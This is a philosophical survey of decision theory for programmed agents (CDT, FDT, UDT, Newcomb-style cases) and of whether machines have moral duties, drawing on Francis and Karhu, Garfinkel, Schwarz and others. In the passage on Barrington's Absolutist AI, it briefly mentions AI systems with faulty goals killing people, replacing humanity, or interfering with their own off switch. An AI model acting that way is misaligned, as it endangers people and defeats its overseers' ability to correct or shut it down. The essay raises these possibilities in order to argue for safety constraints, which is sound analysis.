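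Gregory Kavka found a moral version in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). Suppose a country can deter an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, and retaliation would kill innocent people to no purpose. The attack would kill 10 million people and the retaliation another 10 million. Without the intention, the chance of an attack is 50%, so expected deaths are 5 million. With it, the chance is 1%, and expected deaths are 200,000. Forming the intention seems right, even though carrying it out would be wrong. Kavka added that a rational and good leader can't just form this intention, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. She would have to corrupt herself first. Someone who can build a machine that retaliates automatically doesn't face this obstacle.

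MacAskill accepts Parfit's verdicts but objects to the label "rational irrationality." He says it suggests that one thing is both rational and irrational, when the disposition is rational and the act is irrational.

### Schwarz's engineer

Schwarz accepts that we can compare decision rules by asking which one an engineer should choose for an agent meant to score as much as possible over its lifetime. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he argues that the answer depends on the environment. If someone gives CDT agents excellent options and makes FDT agents choose between bad and worse, the engineer would be foolish to build an FDT agent.

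He also argues that an engineer can change what the agent wants instead of how it decides. A CDT negotiator that values both companies' gains equally will cooperate. Pride can similarly protect someone from blackmail. A man who would rather ruin both himself and his blackmailer than submit will refuse to pay, by ordinary CDT reasoning, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have given people such motives.

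We can use the negotiating game to calculate how much concern for others an agent needs in order to cooperate. Suppose A's program counts every dollar that company B gains as worth *w* dollars. If B cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 + 2*w* to the program and defecting is worth 3. If B defects, cooperating is worth 3*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*. In both cases the program cooperates once *w* exceeds one half.

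But the company paying for the program should hesitate to build a caring one. If B's behaviour doesn't depend on what A has built, a caring program always earns its company $1 million less than a selfish one. Caring pays only if other agents can see it and respond to it, or if the same designer builds both sides and wants both to do well. Changing the agent's goals also doesn't settle whether it acts well. The caring program acts rationally by its own goals, but someone who judges the act by the company's payoffs can still say that defecting would have earned more.

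Schwarz admits that his caring agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but says such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. That is plausible for people, but an engineer writing software has less reason to rely on it, because anyone with the code can often predict what the program will do by running it.

### Is there really more than one question?

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, defended the policy view in an exchange with Garfinkel in November 2019. He argued that the same standards determine whether a decision is good in a brain or in an AI, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators. In his view, moving a process from carbon to silicon doesn't change whether it is working correctly.

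Garfinkel agreed with this, and he could afford to. The line he was drawing runs between acts and procedures, and it runs through humans as well as machines. A person who trains herself to keep promises has chosen a procedure, and we can ask about her as about any program whether a particular act that results is rational. To get from the success of FDT agents to the falsity of CDT, he thought, one needs an argument like this:

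1. Agents that always choose by CDT earn less over their lives than agents that use certain other procedures.
2. An agent should use whichever procedure will earn it the most.
3. So agents should not use CDT as their procedure.
4. If agents should not use a theory as their procedure, that theory is not the correct criterion of rightness.
5. So CDT is not the correct criterion of rightness.

Two-question theorists can accept steps 1 through 3 and reject step 4. Philosophers call a theory self-effacing if, by its own standards, people should not follow it. Utilitarianism is the usual example, and many philosophers think a self-effacing theory can still be true.

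The comparison with utilitarianism only partly fits. People need rules of thumb because they are biased and can't calculate everything, so a perfect calculator could do without them. But a CDT agent with unlimited computing power would still miss out on the million in Newcomb's problem. A better comparison is with a utilitarian whose friends stop trusting her because they can see how she reasons. No amount of calculation would restore their trust, but few people would conclude from her loneliness alone that utilitarianism is false.

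Bensinger also argued that much of CDT's appeal comes from the principle that it can't be rational to do something that will definitely make things worse. But a CDT agent with foresight would turn itself into an agent that sometimes does that. It would lose the feature that made CDT attractive and still earn less than an FDT agent. Garfinkel answered that the principle concerns acts. He found it very hard to believe that walking up to a visible bomb and setting it off could be rational, but had no trouble believing that taking a pill that would later make him do it could be. He acknowledged that this came down to intuition. Another participant wondered whether any criterion could satisfy both demands, and compared the situation to Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method of ranking candidates from voters' rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions.

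Schmied's commitment theory, which recommends the same acts as FDT without calling them rational, comes close to the two-question view. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher who has written on FDT, replied to Schmied that CDT and FDT are both right, because CDT is about the rational act and FDT is about the rational algorithm. Schmied disagreed. In the comments on *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, Schmied also suggested to Dai that rationality might have two facets. Dai worried that the new framing would persuade people in the short run but cause more confusion about the concept later.

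Yudkowsky made the more technical objection that a CDT agent that makes Schmied's general commitment doesn't become an FDT agent, and will lose to anyone who committed themselves earlier. If an extortionist studied the agent last month and irrevocably set his attack in motion because it would be profitable, a commitment the agent makes today comes too late to deter him. Schmied replies that hardly anyone has been predicting human beings closely enough for this to matter. That is less reassuring for an AI system, since outsiders may have spent months studying earlier versions of it.

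### A CDT designer's program

Yudkowsky's objection also matters for the policy view, because it shows that "what the designer should have chosen" has no definite answer until we say how the designer should decide.

- On Monday, a predictor studies the designer's notes and earlier programs, predicts what kind of program she will write, and fills or leaves empty an opaque box.
- On Tuesday, the designer writes her program and installs it.
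- On Wednesday, a second predictor examines the finished program and fills or leaves empty another opaque box.
- On Thursday, the program faces Newcomb's problem twice, once with each predictor's box, and knows which is which.

Both predictors are right 90% of the time. On Tuesday, a CDT designer can still affect Wednesday's prediction, so she writes a program that takes only the opaque box from the second predictor, which is worth $799,000 more to her than taking both. She can't affect Monday's prediction, so her program will take both boxes from the first predictor, and the opaque one will probably be empty.

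Writers on LessWrong call a theory of this kind "Son-of-CDT". As a commenter on *Can you control the past* explains, agents who adopt it one-box only when the prediction comes after the adoption, because they continue to neglect correlations that existed before it. Other designers would write something else:

| Designer reasons by | Program's choice with Monday's predictor | Program's choice with Wednesday's predictor |
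| --- | --- | --- |
| CDT | Both boxes | One box |
| EDT | One box | One box |
| FDT | One box, if the predictor reproduced her reasoning | One box |

The EDT designer treats her own choice on Tuesday as evidence of what the first predictor foresaw, assuming she has no better evidence. The FDT designer's answer depends on how the predictor made the prediction. MacAskill imagines a predictor who relies only on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Such a predictor isn't running anybody's algorithm, so MacAskill thinks FDT, on its most natural reading, would recommend taking both boxes.

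A CDT designer does become far more cooperative if her program can't detect which predictor it faces. If *s* is the probability that the prediction came after she finished the program, one-boxing gains $799,000 with probability *s* and loses $1,000 otherwise, so it is the better choice whenever *s* exceeds 1 in 800.

These designers want the same money and agree on every fact about the boxes. Garfinkel thinks there is less than a 10% chance that research on the correct decision theory will help prevent large-scale accidents with AI, partly because supporters of CDT and EDT already agree about how any given program will behave and what installing it would cause. But the Monday predictor shows that people who agree about all of this can still install different programs, because they disagree about whether to count evidence they can't influence.

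### From the agent to the designer, and further back

Picking the theory whose followers win is difficult because each theory's followers do best by that theory's own measure of expected utility. Jesse Clifton and a co-author, who work on AI safety, report that many people around them think norms of rationality should be chosen this way, but question this view. Bensinger proposed using the utility agents actually get on average. Garfinkel replied that even FDT evaluates decisions by expected value, since otherwise a reckless gambler who got lucky would count as rational.

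Averages also depend on which agents we imagine changing. Garfinkel's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If we imagine changing only one player's algorithm, defecting does better. In the negotiating game, a defector gets 3 against a cooperator, where another cooperator would get 2. If we imagine changing both players' algorithms together, cooperating does better, because two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. A designer who controls both programs can sensibly use the second comparison, but one who controls only her own may have to use the first.

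A defender of the policy view could insist that designers ought to follow FDT as well. But then the designer is one more agent, whose choice is right because the best policy prescribes it, and we have to ask by whose standard that policy is best. If it is the standard of whoever trained or hired her, the same question arises about them. We can end the regress by judging some person's choice simply as an act, but then the theory of right action comes first, and the designer's choice can't replace it. Or we can judge from a standpoint that nobody in the chain need have occupied.

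Counterfactual mugging, where an agent that would pay $100 on tails gets $10,000 on heads, shows how far away that standpoint can be. Suppose the predictor is perfect and examines the program only after the designer has finished it. A designer who chooses before the toss, or who hasn't yet heard the result, values a paying program at $4,950 and builds it. More generally, if she gives heads a probability *h*, the paying program is worth

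*h* × $10,000 − (1 − *h*) × $100,

which is positive whenever *h* is above about 1%. Now suppose she learns before writing any code that the coin landed tails. The $10,000 is out of reach, a paying program can only lose $100, and she should build one that refuses. She would be right to do so by CDT and also by EDT.

A UDT agent in the same position pays. One contributor to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a discussion between researchers at MIRI and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, says that following UDT in effect means doing what one would have committed to without any of one's observations of the universe. But any engineer writing a program already knows a good deal about the world it will run in, and some of that knowledge will count against policies that would have looked excellent without it.

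Schmied uses the version with the digit of pi to argue against MacAskill's global theory. Someone who knows that the digit is even will see no value even in being disposed to pay. Schmied counts this as a failure, because an agent that hadn't anticipated the problem will refuse to pay. MacAskill could reply that a designer who has calculated the digit has no reason to build an agent that pays.

Defenders of UDT can answer that they mean an ideal designer who shares the agent's goals and original prior, not an actual one. This reply is consistent, but it weakens the argument that appeals to what a sensible engineer would install. An engineer who knows that the coin landed tails would install a program that keeps the $100, yet UDT still implies that the program ought to pay.

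## The view that only designers have duties

People who hold the designers-only view think that no act is morally right or wrong for a programmed agent, because the agent has no moral duties. The policy view and the two-question view both assume that some act is right for the agent, though they disagree about which one. On the designers-only view, if a self-driving car swerves into one pedestrian to avoid five, the people who programmed and deployed it may have acted rightly or wrongly, but the car has not.

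### Why present machines have no duties

Francis and Karhu give several reasons for denying that today's autonomous systems have duties. Nothing that happens to such a system makes it better or worse off. It has no special obligations, such as those a parent has to a child, and no permission to favour its own interests. It isn't morally responsible for its behaviour, and it can't recognise a duty or respond to one. This last inability matters most, since it is also why few people think animals or very young children have duties.

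The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued in 2015 that the inability is permanent, at least for machines that follow programs. John Danaher sets out their argument in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015):

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if someone can reduce moral judgment to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Nobody can do that.
3. So machines can't exercise moral judgment.

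They support the second step by citing John McDowell, who held that any moral code, however subtle, will sometimes seem wrong when applied mechanically. Danaher doubts the first step because a programmer can give a machine rules for learning from examples, and the machine can then infer principles that nobody wrote down. This objection has become much stronger since 2015, because the most capable AI systems now get their behaviour from training.

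Training doesn't answer their other argument, that a machine could do everything morality requires and still not do it for moral reasons. Danaher asks how much that matters. Suppose a soldier with sound moral judgment picks the wrong target 20% of the time, because he is slow and misreads the battlefield, while an autonomous weapon with no moral judgment does so 5% of the time. Many people would prefer the weapon. The commander has to choose between them, so we can argue about the case without supposing that the weapon has duties.

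The designers-only view makes it hard to explain how some victims' rights are violated. In *Autonomised harming*, Eggert (2023) points out that people usually think a right is violated only when somebody breaches a duty. If a car without duties kills a pedestrian, we can usually say that its designers or operators violated her rights. But Eggert imagines systems so independent that nobody can trace the harm to a human breach. She considers three responses and finds none satisfactory. We could call such a death bad luck, like a lightning strike, but then the pedestrian's right not to be harmed seems to make no difference. We could say that rights can be violated without any moral agent, but then a falling boulder could violate them too. Designers could make the machine act as though it had duties, but Eggert thinks that complying with a duty requires knowing that one is under it.

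### The Reduction to Acts Thesis

If machines have no duties, designers can't work out how to program them by first asking what the machines ought to do. Designers might still ask what an impartial human may do in the machine's place, and according to the Reduction to Acts Thesis, the answer determines what they may program. The thesis concerns types of act, and Francis and Karhu count two acts as the same type if the acts have the same morally relevant effects. They also set aside cases where someone deploys a machine in a way its programmer never intended.

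The thesis seems to follow from a simple argument:

1. We ought to program machines to do what they ought to do.
2. A machine ought to do what an impartial human ought to do when facing the same choice, because the available acts have the same effects and those effects determine what is right.
3. So we ought to program machines to do what an impartial human ought to do.

Francis and Karhu reject the argument because it presupposes that machines have duties. Thomson's "ought" of proper functioning avoids this objection, since it can apply even to a toaster, but it makes the second step false, as the example of the weapon ordered to fire on a civilian shows. The argument works only if "ought" has the same meaning throughout, and neither meaning makes both premises true.

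The conclusion could still be true even though the argument is bad. Someone could deny that machines have duties and still think that programming a machine to kill is just a slow way of killing, which we should judge like any other killing. Francis and Karhu therefore need cases in which it is right to program a machine to do something that would be wrong for a human to do.

### When other people know the program

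Suppose a police department replaces its hostage negotiators with robots and programs them to respond to every kidnapping with immediate lethal force, which will kill the hostages along with the kidnappers. The department publishes this policy, and would-be kidnappers give up. Francis and Karhu think programming the robots this way may well be permissible. Yet if a kidnapping happened anyway, it seems wrong for a human operator to direct a robot to kill everyone.

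They say the same about a doomsday device that would destroy the world in response to a nuclear attack. This case is Kavka's paradox of deterrence with a machine in place of the leader. If rival states were certain to behave rationally and nothing could go wrong, installing the device publicly would eliminate nuclear war, but destroying the world after an attack would still be wrong.

Both examples depend on very effective deterrence. Suppose there are 100 kidnappings a year with one hostage each, and human negotiators save 95 of the hostages. If the robots kill every hostage, they save lives only if the number of kidnappings falls below five. The doomsday device has to work even better, because a single false alarm would kill everyone. The examples still count against the Reduction to Acts Thesis, since one possible exception is enough to refute a universal claim. But a real designer would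 seldom be justified in building either machine.

Publicity can also make it wrong to program an AI to do something that a human is permitted to do. A human negotiator may be permitted to pay a ransom to save a life, but if a police department announced that its robots would always pay, it could cause many more kidnappings.

Suppose the deterrent program is the best one and a kidnapper takes a hostage anyway. On a moral version of the policy view, the robot ought to fire. On the two-question view, the department was right to build a robot that will now act wrongly. On the designers-only view, the department was right to build it, and there is nothing to judge except what the humans did.

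### Medical Robot

Sometimes nobody reacts to a program, but its designer knows less than an operator would know later. Francis and Karhu describe a medical robot treating three unconscious patients: Ali (blood type A), Bianca (type B) and Annabelle (type AB). All three have a disease that will soon progress to stage A, B or AB, with equal probability, and the stage will be the same for all of them. Each stage is harmless to the patient with the matching blood type and kills the other two. The robot can give a drug to everyone or to no one. The drug reverses the effect, so that the stage kills only the patient with the matching blood type.

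| Stage of the disease | Who dies without the drug | Who dies with the drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Bianca and Annabelle | Ali |
| B | Ali and Annabelle | Bianca |
| AB | Ali and Bianca | Annabelle |

In Case One, a human operator knows which stage the disease has reached. If it is stage A, giving the drug means knowingly killing Ali, who would otherwise be fine, to save the other two. Most people think this is wrong, including many who would divert a runaway train from five people towards one.

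In Case Two, the disease has progressed but the operator doesn't know which stage it has reached, and she has to decide at once. Giving the drug cuts each patient's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3, so it seems permissible.

In Case Three, the disease hasn't progressed yet, and a programmer must decide irrevocably whether the robot will give the drug when it does. The stage will be known by then, but she doesn't know it now, so she can offer each patient the same justification as the operator in Case Two. If she may program the robot to give the drug, and the operator in Case One may not give it, the Reduction to Acts Thesis is false.

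Medical Robot will not persuade utilitarians, because they think the operator should give the drug in Case One as well. They must accept the hostage example, though, since killing hostages after deterrence has failed saves nobody. So the argument from publicity works against a wider range of moral theories, while Medical Robot works only for people who think it is sometimes wrong to kill one person to save two. But Medical Robot does not depend on rational kidnappers or perfect deterrence.

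### The objection from full information

The programmer in Case Three doesn't know which patient will die, but she knows that one will, and that whichever it is, if she had all the facts she would judge it wrong to give the drug. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve proposed the Principle of Full Information for such situations: if you know that you would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state of the world, you should rank them that way now. In Medical Robot, a person who knew the stage would withhold the drug whichever stage it was, so by this principle the programmer should withhold it too.

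Francis and Karhu reply that people with ordinary moral beliefs can't accept the Principle of Full Information. Most people think we should prevent one death rather than any number of headaches. But delivering aspirin puts more vehicles on the roads, and over millions of deliveries the extra traffic is almost certain to kill someone. If we knew who would die, we would choose to save that person rather than relieve all those headaches. The principle therefore implies that we should stop delivering aspirin for headaches, which almost nobody believes.

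They also argue directly for giving the drug, adapting an argument by the philosopher Caspar Hare. In Case Four there are three drugs, one for each patient, and nobody knows the stage. Ali's drug lowers his risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3 and affects no one else. Giving it to him is like operating on an unconscious man, which a surgeon should do if the cancer has a 2/3 chance of killing him and the operation has a 1/3 chance. The same reasoning applies to Bianca and to Annabelle, whether or not the others have had their drugs. Giving all three drugs has exactly the same effects as giving the single drug in Case Two.

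The Principle of Full Information forbids giving all three drugs together, because then we can be sure of killing someone who would have lived. It doesn't forbid giving Ali his drug, because that would save him in two of the stages and kill him in the third. Anyone who accepts both the principle and the common judgment about Case One must therefore say that each drug is permissible given the others but the whole set is not, which is hard to defend.

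Francis and Karhu need only the claim that improving everyone's prospects provides some justification for a program, and that in Medical Robot it provides enough. They don't conclude that a program is permissible whenever it improves everyone's prospects. Mogensen and MacAskill give an example that counts against that stronger claim, in which a town's ambulances have automatic brakes that won't stop for a pedestrian if stopping would lead to more deaths among the patients on board. Everyone in the town might be safer on average, yet most people think installing the brakes would be wrong.

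### Rare cases and large fleets

Talbot, Jenkins and Purves (2017) also start from the claim that robots aren't moral agents, but they draw a more radical conclusion. According to *Robot Ethics 2.0*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of the book that contains their chapter, they argue that an ethics for robots should look only at consequences. They add that humans, who are moral agents, may still do wrong by creating such robots.

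One of their arguments depends on how rarely a machine will face a hard choice. Perhaps it is wrong to kill one person to cure a billion headaches, but permissible to impose a 0.01% chance of death on one person for a 0.01% chance of curing the headaches. That could be so if the moral objection to risking harm shrinks faster than the probability of harm, while the reason to provide a benefit shrinks only in proportion to the probability of the benefit. A designer could then permissibly program a machine to kill one person to cure a billion headaches, provided there was only a 0.01% chance that it would ever have the opportunity.

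Francis and Karhu doubt that reasons against harming and reasons for helping respond to probability so differently. They also point out that companies don't sell one car. If each car has a 0.01% chance of meeting a certain kind of collision, the chance that none of 100,000 cars meets it is

0.9999^100,000 ≈ 0.0045%.

On average, ten of the cars will face this situation. A designer who ignores the rights of the person in the road because the case is rare will almost certainly cause someone's death. The fleet calculation does not affect the Medical Robot example, which depends on ignorance about who will die, not about whether anyone will.

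### Surrogates and overrides

Readers may suspect that designers are using machines to make wrongdoing seem acceptable. In 2015 the philosopher Johann Frick made this suspicion precise with his Decomposition Test. The test divides a procedure into stages, each carried out by a person or a "surrogate for human agency", such as a programmed machine. The procedure is permissible only if the action at every stage is justifiable to each person at that time. The Medical Robot case fails because, when the robot gives the drug, nobody could justify this to the patient who is about to die.

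Frick relies mainly on a case in which a hundred children have paraplegia. A doctor can start an automatic process that picks ten of them by a fair lottery, kills them in medical experiments and uses the results to cure the other ninety. Frick thinks that starting the process would be wrong, but that giving every child a pill with a 90% chance of a cure and a 10% chance of death would be permissible. He attributes the difference to the moment when the process kills ten children whom the lottery has already picked.

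Francis and Karhu change the case to remove this moment. In their version, the doctor presses a button that instantly kills ten children at random, and researchers then study the bodies, which none of the children had objected to. Pressing the button seems just as wrong, so something other than the Decomposition Test must explain why. The explanation may be that the doctor kills the children in order to use their bodies. The new case removes Frick's best evidence for the test but doesn't prove it false, so someone who already thinks of a machine as an extension of its designer can still accept the test.

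A more practical difficulty arises if people can override the machine. Suppose the programmer sets the medical robot to give the drug, the disease reaches stage A, and she could still stop the robot before it kills Ali. She now seems to be in Case One. It would be odd if she were morally required to write the program and then to disable it. Francis and Karhu suggest restricting their claim to programs that nobody can override, since there is no point in writing a program that one knows one will stop. But this would exclude many machines, because designers can usually update or shut down the machines they sell, and often have good reason to keep that ability.

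Alternatively, if the programmer chose a fair program, that might make it permissible to let it run. Suppose ten people can divide some resources equally, so that each gets ten units of well-being, or unequally, so that eight get twelve and two get five. If a fair lottery decides who gets what, the unequal division gives each person an expected 10.6 units. After the lottery we could still divide everything equally, but it seems right to respect the result. In the same way, the programmer might rightly let the robot go ahead. This is McClennen's resolute choice, applied to the human watching the machine. Francis and Karhu can therefore avoid the policy view for machines while relying on something close to it for people.

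They tentatively consider replacing the Reduction to Acts Thesis with a Reduction to Dispositions Thesis, the view that we may program a machine to do something if an impartial human facing the same pattern of situations could permissibly become disposed to do it. They leave open whether this is true. Becoming disposed to act immorally may harm the person or make the world worse in a way that programming a machine doesn't.

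### Absolute constraints

Designers may also have reason to forbid a machine from doing things that would be right for a well-informed human to do. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argues for training AI systems never to perform certain acts, however large the expected benefit. His reasons concern safety and don't depend on whether absolute moral rules are true.

Suppose an AI system calculates that killing millions of innocent people would be best. Its designers might think there is one chance in a million that they would want it to do this, and one in a thousand that it has faulty goals that would make it try. If it does try, faulty goals are about a thousand times more likely to be the explanation than a case its designers would approve of. A prohibition will therefore prevent far more disasters than it causes. Barrington adds that a prohibition would also stop a system from replacing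 humanity with beings that turn resources into happiness more efficiently, and from trying out catastrophic acts to learn from them. It could also help people keep control of a system that prefers to stay switched on, if the system treats interfering with its off switch as forbidden.

An absolute ban on killing can't forbid every act that might kill someone, because then nobody could drive to a shop. In Barrington's model, the agent first estimates how seriously each act is expected to violate its duties and rounds the result. It compares the acts' expected value only if their rounded results tie. Very small risks round to zero, so ordinary benefits can justify them.

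This produces a puzzle closely related to the Medical Robot puzzle. Ronnie is pointing a revolver with 100 chambers at Amber, and one chamber is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, firing will kill her, but many other people will die if he doesn't fire. If an empty chamber is next, firing will only frighten her, and no one else is in danger. Suppose we treat a 1% risk of killing as zero. Ronnie should then pull the trigger, because of the lives he might save. Yet he shouldn't fire if he knows the chamber is loaded, because he would be killing her, or if he knows it is empty, because he would be frightening her for no reason. His choice violates the Sure Thing Principle, which says that if you should do something whether or not a certain fact holds, you should do it without knowing whether it holds.

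Barrington replies that arguments for such principles show only that violating them can lead to worse outcomes, and an absolutist doesn't judge acts by outcomes alone. For a designer, though, the result is strange, because adding a sensor to a robot in Ronnie's place could lead to many deaths. The robot would fire if it couldn't see into the chamber but would never fire if it could.

Copying human moral rules does not guarantee safety either. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) argues that advanced systems following standard versions of deontology, the moral theories built on duties and prohibitions, need not be especially safe, and that designers should prefer safety where it conflicts with deontology. If Barrington and D'Alessandro are right, asking what a good human would do is a poor way to choose a machine's constraints, even when nobody will read its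 program and everyone knows who may be harmed.

### Could machines have duties?

The designers-only view is a claim about the machines people can build now, and its supporters disagree about how long it will stay true. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current systems lack genuine agency of any kind, partly because they operate within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. That describes a chess engine well but is less convincing for a system whose training lets it handle requests its designers never considered. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, rely instead on the claim that artificial agents can't understand the value of human life, and hold that a human combatant can't transfer his privilege of targeting enemy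 combatants to a robot.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) extends the designers-only view to language models, arguing that training a model to behave well constrains its behaviour but doesn't make it a moral agent. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that if the purpose of holding agents to account is to maintain or improve society, we should hold only humans to account. This argument is more durable because it doesn't depend on what machines lack, so it could still apply to a machine that reasoned about morality as well as any person. But it concerns whom to treat as a moral agent, and a machine that nobody should hold to account might still have duties.

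Other philosophers think that moral agency depends on what a system can do. As *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes their position, an AI system could be a moral agent if its organisation were complex enough to support rationality, interaction and normative judgment. Their opponents typically require consciousness, or an ability to act for reasons and not merely in accordance with them. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues on engineering grounds that a useful military robot would have to distinguish combatants from civilians, as human soldiers must, and that because it will sometimes err, it should also be able to interpret and respond to human blame. Those abilities alone wouldn't show that the robot understood why the distinction matters, and sceptics deny that it would. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, thinks robots may some day act from ethical principles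 as well as in line with them.

Designers may need machines that make moral judgments whether or not the machines have duties. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine can't be both good and generally intelligent without making such judgments itself. Cognitive scientist Ron Chrisley argues, in the abstract for Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Ron Chrisley* (2020), that ethical AI systems will have to deliberate but shouldn't reason about their own obligations, because they won't have any for the foreseeable future. A machine could avoid that mistake by working out what to do from its designers' and operators' duties, reasoning about what they may permissibly have it do.

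Lawmakers could also give machines duties without settling the philosophical dispute. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues to treat AI agents as "legal actors", which have legal duties without being legal persons. Such an agent would refuse an illegal order even from the people it works for. Its legal duties would not depend on what its designer chose, although designers would have a duty to build agents that comply.

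If machines became moral agents, some arguments against the Reduction to Acts Thesis would weaken. If a police department built a robot that could understand why killing hostages is wrong, and then made it kill them, the department would be forcing a moral agent to do wrong. And if the robot could act on that understanding, it might refuse, so kidnappers would have less to fear.

### Duties and rationality

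Denying that machines have duties doesn't settle what is rational for them. A chess program has no moral duties, but it can still blunder and lose a won game. Its designer may have made no mistake, since a program that never blundered might be too slow for the hardware it runs on. We can therefore criticise the move, given the goal of winning, without criticising the program's morals or the designer's choice. The same goes for a program that leaves $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist can accept everything Francis and Karhu write about duty and still call the program's choice irrational.

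Some arguments for the designers-only view would, if they succeeded, also cast doubt on whether AI systems can choose rationally. If Formosa and colleagues are right that current systems lack genuine agency, it is doubtful that these systems have goals by which we could call their choices rational. The same is true if machines can't act for reasons of any kind, moral or otherwise. But people who make these arguments have to explain why we can call a chess program's move a blunder. They could say that the program malfunctioned, like a toaster that doesn't toast, but it may have run exactly as its designer intended. They could instead say that "blunder" only ranks the move below another legal move. But a decision theorist needs only that ranking to compare the program's acts, provided the other move was really available to it.

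## Whether a program can do otherwise

Give a deterministic program the same input twice and it will give the same output twice. If company A's negotiator is going to defect against a certain opponent, that was settled when somebody installed it. This thought supports an argument for reducing act to design that doesn't mention predictors or expected value:

1. A deterministic program has only one possible output for a given input.
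2. So when it runs, it can't do anything other than what it does.
3. An agent ought to do something only if it is able to do it. Philosophers call this principle "ought implies can".
4. So when the program runs, it can't be true that it ought to do anything else.
5. The designer could have chosen a different program.
6. So the only real "ought" is the designer's.

The premise about outputs holds even though many AI systems choose partly at random. Their random numbers usually come from another deterministic program, whose starting number we can count as part of the input. Genuine randomness wouldn't help much, since a program whose output depends on a coin toss doesn't control how the coin lands.

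The premise about the designer is much less certain. Her brain is a physical system, and physicists don't know whether the laws of nature are deterministic. If they are, the state of her brain and its surroundings allowed only one choice of program. By the reasoning of the first four steps, it then can't be true that she ought to have chosen another, so there is no designer's "ought" for the program's to reduce to.

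The negotiator would have cooperated if its payoffs had been different, just as the designer would have chosen differently if she had seen a reason to. The argument therefore needs another sense of "can", one that applies to the designer and not to the program. The program may lack the designer's consciousness and understanding of morality. That would be a reason to deny that it has duties, but it wouldn't show that it lacks alternatives.

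### Duties that an agent can't help fulfilling

Even if determinism removes the program's alternatives, the conclusion doesn't follow, for a reason found in a debate about human beings. The philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji argues that determinism would abolish all moral obligation. Elzein (2020), in *Determinism, “Ought” Implies “Can” and Moral Obligation*, shows that this argument needs two principles. The first, "ought implies can", entails that people who can never act otherwise than they do never have a duty to act otherwise. They might still have duties to do what they in fact do. To rule those out, Haji adds a second principle, that "ought" implies "able not to", meaning that someone ought to do a thing only if she could refrain from it.

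The argument about programs has the same gap. If the negotiator cooperates and couldn't have defected, "ought implies can" entails only that it had no duty to defect, which leaves open whether it ought to cooperate.

Elzein thinks we have little reason to accept Haji's second principle. She couldn't bring herself to saw off a healthy child's arms, even for money, yet she plainly ought not to do it. "Ought implies can" is attractive because it is unreasonable to demand the impossible, but it isn't unreasonable to demand what someone will inevitably do. Other kinds of reasons work the same way. A starving person who can't resist eating has as much reason to eat as anyone, although one who can't eat may have none.

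Haji has a better argument for the principle. Suppose our duty is to bring about the best world we can. The sun will rise tomorrow in every world we can bring about, so we seem to have a duty to make it rise. Haji avoids this absurd result by holding that we have a duty to bring about something only if we can prevent it. Elzein avoids it by limiting duties to outcomes that depend on our intentions. Her restriction excludes the sunrise and keeps the duty not to maim children, so it fits our judgments better. It also suits programs, because the negotiator's offer, unlike the sunrise, depends on its calculations.

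If nobody ever has a duty to act otherwise than they do, we still get the strange result that nobody ever fails in a duty. Elzein imagines Ada, who will inherit a fortune if she lets her unconscious uncle die. If Ada walks away, then on this view she had no duty to call an ambulance. Elzein argues that this needn't affect Ada's deliberation, because she can see that saving him is better and doesn't know beforehand which choice she is determined to make. But the same principle implies that no program ever does what it ought not to, however badly it behaves.

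We can avoid that result by asking what "can" means. Haji's argument needs a single sense of "can" in which "ought implies can" is true and determinism implies that nobody can do otherwise. He recognises that if "she can do it" only meant "she would do it if she chose to", determinism would be no threat. Elzein grants him the stronger sense for the sake of argument, but doubts that it is the one in "ought implies can". Computer scientists have defined "can" more exactly, and by their definitions a deterministic program often can do what it won't do.

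### McCarthy's "can"

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wanted machines that choose by comparing the things they can do. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) write that such a machine must be able to show that it has alternatives "without denying that it is a deterministic machine". They treat the world as a set of connected automata, which are simple machines that send each other signals. To find out what one automaton can do, we disconnect its output lines and send our own signals along them. The automaton can bring about a result if some sequence of signals on those lines would lead to it.

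Their example has three automata. The second stores a number that starts at 0 and can never go down. At the first step, the first automaton sends it a 2, so the number jumps from 0 to 2 and is never 1. But if the first automaton's line had carried a 1, the number would have become 1, so the first automaton can put the second into state 1. The third automaton can't, because whatever it sends is added to the first automaton's 2. McCarthy (2000) says that the first automaton can put the second into state 1 but won't.

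Whether a program can do otherwise depends on where we draw the boundary between it and the rest of the world. The same is true of a person. If we draw the boundary at his joints, he can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would carry him over. If we draw it where the nerves meet the muscles, he can't jump over the building, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned. If we draw it where he makes decisions, he can't dial the president's private number, because he doesn't know it. If we keep narrowing the notion of "can", eventually people can do only what they actually do. McCarthy and Hayes call that narrowest notion superfluous and see no need to pick a single best one.

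The argument for reduction uses the narrowest notion of "can" for the program and a wider one for the designer. The negotiating program can cooperate if we treat its output as open, just as the designer can type another program if we treat what she types as open. Either treatment is legitimate, but nothing justifies using the narrowest notion for the program alone.

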